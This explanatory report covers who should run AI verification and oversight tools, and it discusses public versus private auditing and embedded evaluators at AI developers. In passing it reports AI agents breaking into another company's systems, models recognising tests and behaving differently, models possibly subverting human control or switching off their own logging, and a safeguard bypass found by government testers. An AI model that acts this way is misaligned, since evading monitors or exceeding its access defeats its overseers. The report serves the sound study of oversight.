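# Who should run AI verification and oversight tools, and how their misuse can be limited

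## What are AI oversight tools, and how can they be misused?

An AI oversight tool is a method or device that lets one party check what another is doing with artificial intelligence. A regulator might use one to find out whether a company tested a model before selling it, a company to find customers who are using its chatbot to write malware, and a government to find out whether a rival state is secretly training a large model. Public information rarely settles these questions, because developers hold back part of what they know. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives two reasons for this: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. So someone has to check on the public's behalf, and whoever does will see information that others had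 reason to keep private.

Most oversight tools are *dual-use tools*, meaning they can serve safety but also surveillance, coercion or commercial advantage. For example, a log that can be used to identify people who asked a chatbot about nerve agents can also be used to identify people who asked about divorce. The *operator* of a tool is whoever runs it and sees its results, such as a cloud company that screens its customers' accounts for fraud.

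### What the tools observe

The most familiar tools examine models. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, it might measure how well the model can hack or how often it lies. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. The *evaluator* is the person or organisation that does the testing, such as the nonprofit METR.

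How much an evaluator can learn about a model depends on their access to it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into levels. With *black-box access*, the evaluator can only query the model and read its outputs, much as a customer does in a chat window. With *white-box access*, the evaluator can inspect the model's parameters and internal workings, and can retrain it to remove its refusals and see how it then behaves. *Grey-box access* is between the two. For example, the evaluator might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, but not the parameters that produced it.

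An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider whose access to a developer's systems and staff is close to an employee's. Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and internal tools in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. People can disagree about how much access qualifies. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

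*Verification* means checking whether a claim or commitment is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of checking a company's statement about how much computing went into training a model. An *audit* is an examination of a developer, model or facility against a rule, a standard or the developer's own claims. An auditor might go through a company's records to see whether it ran every test it promised in its safety policy. The reliability of the result depends on the auditor's competence and independence.

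Other tools monitor users. A chatbot company logs what people type and runs software on the logs to find misuse. Companies often keep these logs alongside *telemetry*, the data that a device or program reports about its own state and activity. For example, a phone sends its maker a report of which apps crashed, and an AI chip reports its temperature and power draw.

*Location verification* establishes where a chip is, for instance by timing how long a signal takes to reach it and return. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. *Attestation*, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs, helps confirm that the answer comes from the right chip. A bank's app may ask a phone for such a statement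 to confirm that nobody has altered the operating system.

*Workload verification* establishes what kind of computation chips carried out, which their location doesn't reveal, such as whether a data centre that claims only to answer customers' queries (inference) has in fact been training a new model. This needs its own tool because, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, inspectors walking through a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computing. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how states might restrain AI development, sets the demanding standard that monitoring should tell training from inference and confirm that only approved work is running, ideally without being overly invasive. States that don't trust such monitoring would have to open all their workloads to inspection, or switch the chips off while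 a rival's inspectors watch.

Even perfect workload verification would miss some misuse, because misuse often depends on what people do with the result of a computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that a device on the chip cannot detect this. For example, either attackers or defenders of a computer network might search it for weaknesses.

### The dual-use warning

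*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) sorts the technical side of AI governance into a grid. The rows are *capacities*, the things an overseer needs to be able to do, such as assess a system, gain access to it or verify claims about it. The columns are *targets*: data, compute (hardware and computing resources), models and algorithms, and deployment. The tools above fit into the grid as follows.

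| Tool | What comes under observation | Capacity | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A model's abilities and behaviour | Assessment | Models and algorithms |
| Audit | A developer's practices and claims | Verification | Deployment |
| Log monitoring | What users write and receive | Access | Deployment |
| Location verification | Where a chip is | Verification | Compute |
| Workload verification | What chips are computing | Assessment and verification | Compute |

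Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave the operator out of the grid because they avoid taking a position on which tools are desirable. But they warn that while hardware monitoring could make the private development of the largest models more visible, people could also use it to "unreasonably surveil individuals" who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes.

Suppose a monitoring system records how busy each chip is, which other chips it exchanges data with, and which account pays for the time. Ten thousand chips working in step for two months would look like a large training run, which the overseer wants to detect. Eight chips busy over one weekend might belong to a human-rights group analysing footage of police violence, and the overseer could identify the group from the same kind of record. Reporting only activity above a certain scale would spare small users, but whoever sets that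 threshold can lower it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises the worry that chip monitoring would give governments too much control, then notes that authoritarian governments already use facial recognition and internet censorship. This is a fair reply to fears about tracking individuals, since most people will never rent a cluster of AI chips. It is less convincing when the fear is about companies, because facial recognition doesn't let a government see into a competitor's training run.

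### Surveillance, coercion and the taking of secrets

*Surveillance of people* is the most obvious misuse. A company might build software to find users who ask its chatbot about explosives. An interior ministry could then obtain the right to search the same logs, and use the same software to list everyone who asked how to organise a strike. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) makes the general point using communications metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. It shows that one analysis can serve fraud detection or political repression. The paper lists settings that earlier research links to harm, including monitoring without consent, the targeting of dissidents and automated consequences. These settings depend on how a tool is used, so inspecting the code would not reveal them.

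*Coercion* means using the power to act on a result, or to withhold one, to put pressure on companies or political opponents. In a hypothetical case, a government office must clear every new model before release. A company's chief executive criticises the president, and the office finds reasons to keep testing that company's model for four months, after clearing a competitor's in a week. A government can easily be a company's tester and its adversary at the same time. *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in May 2026 three developers joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting a US Commerce Department centre review models before release. The same article covers a dispute over whether the Defense Department could legally declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, though this is not evidence that anyone used the testing as leverage.

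*Taking commercial secrets* requires access to revealing information, but no authority over anyone. For example, an inspector checking that a foreign data centre keeps to an agreed limit on training could work out from the chips' activity how the developer arranged the training run, then pass the method to a company at home. Less serious leaks are possible in ordinary testing. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with grey-box access could infer a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, and that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them, though they think leaks are unlikely. Leaks could also damage safety directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that developers who learn of a competitor's breakthrough through monitoring would use it to speed up their own work.

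Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret, since a developer who knows them can prepare a model for the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

Designing a tool to give its operator only a yes or no leaves little to spy on or steal, but it doesn't prevent coercion. The official in the example only had to delay the yes, which didn't require knowing the details of the model.

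### Four questions for any tool

Four questions cover most of what matters about an oversight tool: who collects the data, who may query it, who may act on it, and who can change the tool. A company's log of chatbot conversations is a simple example, and ChatGPT's log is well documented.

OpenAI collects prompts, uploaded files, internet addresses, device details and the user's general location, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). The policy does not cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, who have separate agreements.

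More people may query the log than many users probably assume. OpenAI monitors content to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse, and vendors handle personal data on its instructions. The administrator of a workplace account may read an employee's conversations. Outside contractors also grade conversations to improve the models, according to *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, a Czech article on Cnews.cz that relays reporting by 404 Media. Software strips out personal details first, but OpenAI admits that it can miss some. The setting that permits this review is on by default for personal accounts and off for business ones, and users can turn it off. Konnath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* that two users have since sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled them about such review.

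OpenAI can ban an account based on what it finds in its logs. It may also pass data to government authorities, without a judge's approval, if it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken the law or even just its own terms. Other companies act on their logs too. A Florida woman faced charges in October 2026 after Anthropic's system flagged her conversations for human review and the company contacted the police, according to TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*.

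OpenAI can change the tool because it writes both the policy and the software, and users control a few settings, but outsiders can change it too. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that deleted chats are normally scheduled for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. In May 2025 a magistrate judge hearing a copyright case ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. The district judge upheld the order, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). Until the duty ended on 26 September 2025, OpenAI could not keep its promise to remove the chats that users deleted. A month later, OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) said that the company still held some user data from April to September, which only a small, audited legal and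 security team could access.

### Insiders, outsiders and new purposes

The same harm can come about by different routes, and a lock on one of them may do nothing for the others.

Encryption that keeps out intruders does not stop an authorised operator from misusing a tool, because the operator already has the password. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use: audit trails that record who opened which file, access limited to what each role requires, and separation of duties, so that no one person controls a whole process. These should catch a rogue employee, but they are much less effective when the organisation's leaders order the misuse, unless someone outside the organisation reads the audit trail.

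A stronger approach is to keep the raw data from the operator. *Confidential computing* processes data in a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner should not be able to read. A hospital could use it to analyse patient records on a rented server without showing them to the server's owner. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. A person could prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth, and a developer might prove that a training run stayed under a limit without disclosing the model. Charnock and colleagues caution that these privacy-preserving tools probably have to become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale.

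Protecting against theft by outsiders requires ordinary security and holding less data. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that a system that gathers signals from inside AI companies becomes a valuable target for espionage and competitive intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that a well-resourced attacker could also compromise some hardware-based monitoring mechanisms and leak sensitive information through them.

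Gradual extension is harder to spot because it happens through changes to the rules, without a break-in or a violation. The 2025 court order, for example, lawfully turned a chat service's records into a store of possible evidence. An audit trail would show only authorised people doing authorised things. The appropriate safeguard is *purpose limitation*, the rule that data or powers obtained for one purpose may not be used for another. Under such a rule, police could not search a city's toll-camera records to find out who drove to a protest. The rule has to bind whoever can change the tool, which a company's own policy does only weakly, since the company can revise it. The permitted purposes also have to be narrow. OpenAI's privacy policy lists monitoring for misuse, research, the development of new features and, for users of its Free and Go plans, personalised advertising as purposes for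 personal data. A rule that allowed all of these would forbid little.

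## Which audits should public bodies run, and which can be left to private auditors?

In the United States, a federal agency checks the safety of new aircraft itself, but private auditors check radio devices. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in other risky industries to work out how governments should divide the auditing of advanced AI between public and private auditors. Eight are American and cover aircraft, radio devices, medical devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

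A public body can do an audit itself or appoint a private auditor to do it. The government can also let companies choose and pay their own auditors, or rely on the companies' internal auditors. Auditors later in this list are generally less independent, but more flexible and more familiar with the product. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that these are idealised types. For example, an appointed auditor is less independent if it also sells consulting to the company.

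### Developing, collecting and judging

Stein and colleagues split an audit into three jobs that different organisations can do. *Developing* the audit means deciding what to test and how. *Collecting evidence* means running the tests, reading the records and inspecting the premises. *Judging evidence* means deciding what the results show and whether the company must do more. In a restaurant inspection, for example, a ministry could write the hygiene rules, a private laboratory could take the swabs, and a city official could decide whether the kitchen stays open.

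Each job in an audit offers different opportunities for misuse. Whoever collects the evidence usually sees the most secrets, and whoever judges it may be able to hold back a product. Someone who only develops the test might never see the model.

### Criticality, efficiency, suitability

The logic that Stein and colleagues propose for choosing an auditor has three steps. It starts with how *critical* the audit is, which depends on four factors:

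- *Risk uncertainty* is how poorly people understand the dangers.
- *Harm to third parties* is how badly things could go for people outside the company, such as those who live near a nuclear plant.
- *Verification cost* is the effort needed to check the company's claims. It is low for a calculation on paper and high for a test flight.
- *Information sensitivity* is the damage that could follow if someone misused what the auditor learns.

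When criticality is high, independence matters most, so a public body or an auditor it appoints should run the audit. Stein and colleagues would let companies select their own auditors only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised.

The next step is to assess *efficiency*, meaning who has the staff, skills and access to do the job, or could acquire them. *Market concentration* matters here because it affects the number of audits. An agency might be able to closely examine the models of six developers, but not thousands of gadgets from hundreds of manufacturers. The last step is to pick the auditor whose characteristics fit, which may mean a different one for each of the three jobs.

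To compare the regimes, the authors rated every factor as low, medium or high using rough proxies. They judged verification cost by how invasive the testing is, and information sensitivity by the secrecy rules that cover the product. They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. For AI, they assumed two developers with a 25% share each and four with 12.5% each. This gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, well above the 1,000 they count as high.

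They then ranked the regimes by how much of the auditing public bodies do, and found that public involvement tends to be greater where criticality and market concentration are higher. Aviation ranks second, behind nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies are heavily involved in developing aviation audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. Checking an aircraft takes on-site inspections and experiments in real conditions, and a few large firms dominate the industry. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body's main job is to check the auditors. A faulty device rarely does much harm to outsiders, and there are too many kinds of device for an agency to examine each one. By the authors' estimate, about 1,800 federal employees work on aviation audits and eight work on radio device audits.

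This comparison describes what governments do, which may not be what works. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure how effective the audits were. They assumed, following an economic theory of hybrid governance, that a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics match the conditions of the industry. Aviation is a reason to be careful with that assumption. It ranks near the top for public involvement, yet *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification and deference to a manufacturer.

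### What this means for AI

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in testing models for critical risks, such as threats to national security, when the tests need grey-box or white-box access and reveal sensitive information. The testing team could combine officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Private auditors could handle most governance and security audits, as well as black-box benchmarks, because these are more standardised and usually reveal less. A public body would accredit the private auditors and impose consequences for bad work.

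One estimate is that a jurisdiction the size of the US would need hundreds of public auditing staff for AI. It applies the ratio of staff to revenue in other regulated industries to the 2024 revenue of the US generative AI industry, which its authors put at $25 billion. Aviation's ratio gives 600 to 900 public auditors, the ratio for medical devices gives 100 to 200, and the ratio for nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000. The authors call their estimate simplistic. Revenue is also a questionable guide to workload, because a developer can increase its revenue by raising prices without having more models to test.

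They also asked 11 people who work on AI audits how much labour each kind of audit takes. If the risks prove high, a single round of expert adversarial testing could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. Penetration tests and other security checks would need two to five people for a month. By these estimates, the work proposed for public bodies is also the most labour-intensive.

### Who should write the tests?

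Stein and colleagues say less about who should develop tests, beyond expecting every type of auditor to contribute. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question. Stein co-wrote it, so the two frameworks are not independent.

They describe four ways to develop tests for advanced AI models. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests these models, can develop a test alone. This protects classified information and keeps the institute independent of companies, but it is expensive and doesn't help outside evaluators grow. The institute can instead work with contracted experts, which brings in rare skills but requires more coordination. It can also give grants to independent third parties, who have more freedom to experiment but less quality control. The fourth option is for AI companies to develop tests themselves. They have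 the expertise and access, but also a conflict of interest.

The memo refers to nine criteria for choosing among these approaches but numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: what expertise it calls for, how secret the information is, how urgently a test is needed, and how far the test's developer needs to share the public's interest in preventing the harm. The other four concern the method: what model access it needs, how much it costs, what technical skills it involves, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works. A government would use the criteria to identify who can develop a given test, then choose among those candidates by speed and independence.

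Verifiability is probably the most useful addition to the earlier framework. A company has a reason to write a test that its own model will pass, but this matters less if a public body could quickly detect a bad test. Suppose a company writes a test of whether models refuse to help with phishing emails. An agency could run it on a model known to write them, and if that model also passed, the agency would know the test was useless.

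Urgency can also change whether a public body or a private auditor should run an audit. If serious harm may be close and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would give the work to whoever can finish it soonest.

### Biological weapons, hiring software and model weights

Audits of whether a model could help with biological weapons are among the most critical, because the victims could be people who have never used the model and there are many uncertain ways in which a model might contribute. Thurnherr and colleagues divide the development of these tests according to the information involved. Testing whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced weapon could require classified knowledge, so they assign that test to public bodies. Other tests measure whether a model helps people use information that is already public. One way to do this is an *uplift study*, which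 compares how well people do a task with and without the model. For these tests, they would have public bodies fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

A public body should collect the evidence, appointing biologists where it lacks its own. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute says it wants access to a version of the model without trained refusals for this work, because a refusal can hide what the model knows. It also wants regular technical discussions with the developer's staff. Detailed modelling of the risk often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm, which a state body is better placed to obtain. The public body should also judge the results, though there are limits to what it can conclude. When the institute wrote the paper,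 before changing its name in February 2025, it thought the science was not mature enough to certify a model as safe.

Audits for *discrimination in hiring software* call for a different split between public bodies and private auditors. Stein and colleagues did not study product audits, but the same questions apply. Discrimination can seriously harm applicants, who did not choose the software. But the danger is familiar, and at least one common measure is simple. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If the software recommends 30% of the men who apply and 18% of the women, the gap is 12 percentage points. If thousands of employers use such software, an agency could not examine every case itself.

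A private auditor may not need to see much of the software to measure the gap. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained another network to estimate each one's gap using 4 to 100 queries. Extra queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internals did.

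This assumes honest answers, though. In another of their experiments, the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one. Access to the model's internals was decisive in catching this. The classifiers were far simpler than commercial software, but a hiring vendor could similarly cheat by recognising the auditor's test applications and giving them fairer scores. So the regulator should be able to order a deeper inspection when it suspects manipulation.

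A public body should develop the hiring audit, because how large a gap between groups should be legal is a political choice. An appointed private auditor could collect and judge the evidence, while the public body repeats a sample of the audits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) supports having a regulator choose the auditor, or a central fund pay for the work, since auditors hired by the companies they audit may have financial conflicts of interest.

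It is harder to decide who should audit the *protection of model weights*. Weights are the parameters that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes such theft among the risks that auditors should cover, and recommends learning from penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. Stein and colleagues would leave most security audits to private firms because other industries have mature methods for them, but they make an exception for audits that would reveal information harmful to the public. Their case studies don't settle whether this exception covers audits of weight protection, since public bodies judge the cybersecurity of nuclear plants but leave most auditing of power grids to others.

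One solution is to divide the audit by type of attacker. Private firms know how to check ordinary defences, such as whether former employees can still log in. A government is likely to know more about how foreign intelligence services break in, so it should help develop the tests for those attacks. Appointed private testers could then collect evidence on the developer's premises and judge it against a public standard. The public body would normally receive their verdict but not the full list of weaknesses, because that list would help anyone who wanted to steal the model's weights, including the government's own hackers.

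| Policy issue | Who develops | Who collects | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Public body, plus funded outside groups where the information is public | Public body with appointed specialists | Public body |
| Discrimination in hiring software | Public body | Private auditor appointed by the regulator | The same auditor, with public spot checks |
| Protection of model weights | Public body with private security experts | Appointed private testers, on site | The same testers, against a public standard |

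### When the public body is the likely misuser

Stein and colleagues treat sensitive information as a reason to choose a public auditor. They suggest that public bodies, which can get security clearances, may be more trustworthy with information that bears on national security.

Their own ratings offer little support for this. Public bodies take part in all three jobs in four of the nine regimes (nuclear cybersecurity, aviation, medical devices and online platforms). The average ratings for these four regimes and the other five follow, with low counted as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

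| Factor | Public bodies take part in all three jobs | Other regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Verification cost | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Risk uncertainty | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Harm to third parties | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| Market concentration | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Information sensitivity | 2.25 | 2.6 |

Of these factors, only information sensitivity has a higher average rating where public bodies do less of the work. Medical devices rate low on it, although a public agency audits them closely. Power grids and radio devices rate high, although private parties do most of the work. (The paper's appendix gives radio devices the high rating, but its main text describes information about them as less sensitive.) Nine regimes with rough ratings are not conclusive evidence, but they give no reason to think that sensitive information alone calls for a public auditor.

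The argument also fails to distinguish information that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands from information that would be most dangerous in the government's. A state with its own weapons experts probably gains little power over its citizens by learning that a chatbot can describe a pathogen. It could gain a lot from an audit that required it to read users' conversations. If an audit examined how a model answers questions about the ruling party, a public body that both collected and judged the answers could press the developer to change them. Stein and colleagues concede in an appendix that politics or corruption can compromise a public body, but none of their three steps counts this against choosing one. Before treating sensitivity as a reason to choose a public body, a government should ask who would be harmed if that body misused what it learned.

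Dividing an audit among separate bodies could remove much of the danger. In the example of the ruling party, a public body could publish the method, a university team could run the questions, and a separate panel could judge the answers. An official who wanted to punish a developer would then need help from people outside the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly favours private auditing under public oversight, because it expects this to stop power over AI oversight from concentrating in one institution. Internal barriers, such as the AI Security Institute's need-to-know groups and code names for companies, protect less well because an agency's leaders could presumably override them.

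Dividing audits between public bodies and private auditors fails as a safeguard if the public body can demand whatever the private auditors have collected. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to have access to auditors' information as well as companies', so that they can learn from it and review the auditors' work. If that access were unlimited, the regulator could obtain the secrets without running the audits itself. Some existing regimes are narrower. For company accounts and power-grid cybersecurity, public bodies get access only when they suspect a problem.

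Dividing the work of an audit can also make the audit worse. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that interpreting a result may require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. For example, a panel might mistake a high score on a set of biology questions for a sign of danger if it doesn't know that the questions came from an undergraduate textbook.

### Slow or under-skilled agencies

A public body that never abuses its position could still run audits badly. *Auditing large language models* (2023) accepts that a government agency could make pre-release audits uniform and independent, but warns that it might also delay products and stifle innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise.

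The US seems to have this problem. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that reviews models before release, took on more work through the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers this too little for its work. Stein and colleagues found that deep-learning engineers earned about $150,000 to $182,000 in 2024. At those salaries, the whole budget would pay for 80 to 100 engineers and leave nothing for computing, while Stein and colleagues estimated that hundreds of staff would be needed.

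FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre costing $67 million to $155 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cautions that more money might not give the centre enough authority, because its current responsibilities are not codified.

A public body can still work quickly. The AI Security Institute designs and approves its tests before it gets access to a model. It aims to finish a light round of automated testing, including the report, within one to two weeks, and to spend several weeks only on models that raise concerns. This depends on having skilled staff ready before a developer announces a release. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts for busy periods. Outside capacity would also help if a public institute's budget were cut. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that such an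 institute could become a single point of failure.

When public testers are scarce, they should start with work that private auditors can't easily take on, such as the classified part of a biological weapons test. Audits of hiring systems can go to private firms much sooner. This division of work can change as methods mature. In several of the industries that Stein and colleagues studied, including aviation and medical devices, public bodies turned what they learned from doing audits into standards, then passed some of the work to private auditors. An agency that does this still needs enough skilled people to repeat a private audit from scratch, because otherwise it can't tell a careful auditor from a lenient one.

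## Who should test models inside AI companies, and who should pay them?

Public agencies have few skilled testers, so small outside groups do much of the closest work on advanced models. Some of the best known are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; and Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave. Most such groups are nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

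Until recently, outside testers often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where the model runs, and testers can learn little about those by querying the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research adds that final tests could not have caught the problem behind this attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

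### What an embedded evaluator does

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge, promising "employee-like access". OpenAI published its principles for this work ten days later. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they centre on the *safety case*, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A safety case consists of specific claims that evidence can test, and must state its assumptions and the remaining risks. Evaluators would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff kept to the conditions. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, they would also examine safeguards,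 dangerous capabilities and serious incidents.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software catches any attempt by a model to switch off its own logging. Someone with only a chat window could do little to check this. An embedded evaluator could read a sample of the sessions that the software marked as harmless, ask the developer's engineers which systems the software doesn't cover, and run the model in the company's own simulations to see which attempts go undetected.

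Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) proposes a similar design, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their jobs differ considerably:

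- *Apollo Research* is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it.
- *METR* plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for success.) It would set its own priorities within that run.
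- *Transluce* will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes.
- *Goodfire*, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

### Access, publication and consequences

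AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is a useful standard for comparison. Its signatories want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. That access would include private conversations with relevant staff, but not customers' sensitive data.

OpenAI's pilots fall well short of this, and Transluce says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo Research may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If other employees approach Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages,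 according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The interview rules matter because employees know where the problems are. An engineer who thinks a safety test is worthless may not say so in an interview her employer arranged, and the company could also leave her off the list of interviewees.

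The new agreements have better publication terms than older ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from earlier contracts, under which evaluators needed written approval to publish and the contract terms were confidential. An evaluator could have needed OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what restrictions it had worked under. Apollo Research and Transluce are now allowed to explain publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions.

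OpenAI still controls a lot of what the public will learn. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is awkward because examining such models is one of the main reasons to embed evaluators.

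METR's recent work at Anthropic is an example of redaction in practice. METR spent 11 weeks there studying whether AI was speeding up AI research, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had negotiated the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

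Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that METR's assessment was separate from Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators.

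When outside testers report a problem, few consequences are guaranteed besides publicity. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic was free to reject that judgement. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case with higher stakes, in which the UK AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and it released the model although the institute had not been able to verify the final version of the safeguards.

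| Terms | Access | Publication | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Same as senior risk staff | Evaluator has editorial control, with narrow and temporary redactions | Evaluator can go straight to the board |
| Apollo Research's principles | Enough to verify or falsify safety claims | Public reports | Finding should carry weight in development decisions |
| OpenAI's principles | Proportionate, within legal, security and commercial limits | Company may request redactions | Company gets time to fix the problem before publication |
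| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods, with approved interviewees | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Apollo Research can publish its conclusion |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | Nothing on internal-only models | Full report goes to a board committee |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | Extensive internal data, but no unrestricted access | Anthropic may redact anything non-public | METR can publish its disagreement |

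### Reasons to go easy on a developer

An evaluator that depends on a developer has reasons to go easy on it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember who worked on the state's new auditing laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI auditing to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports both concerns.

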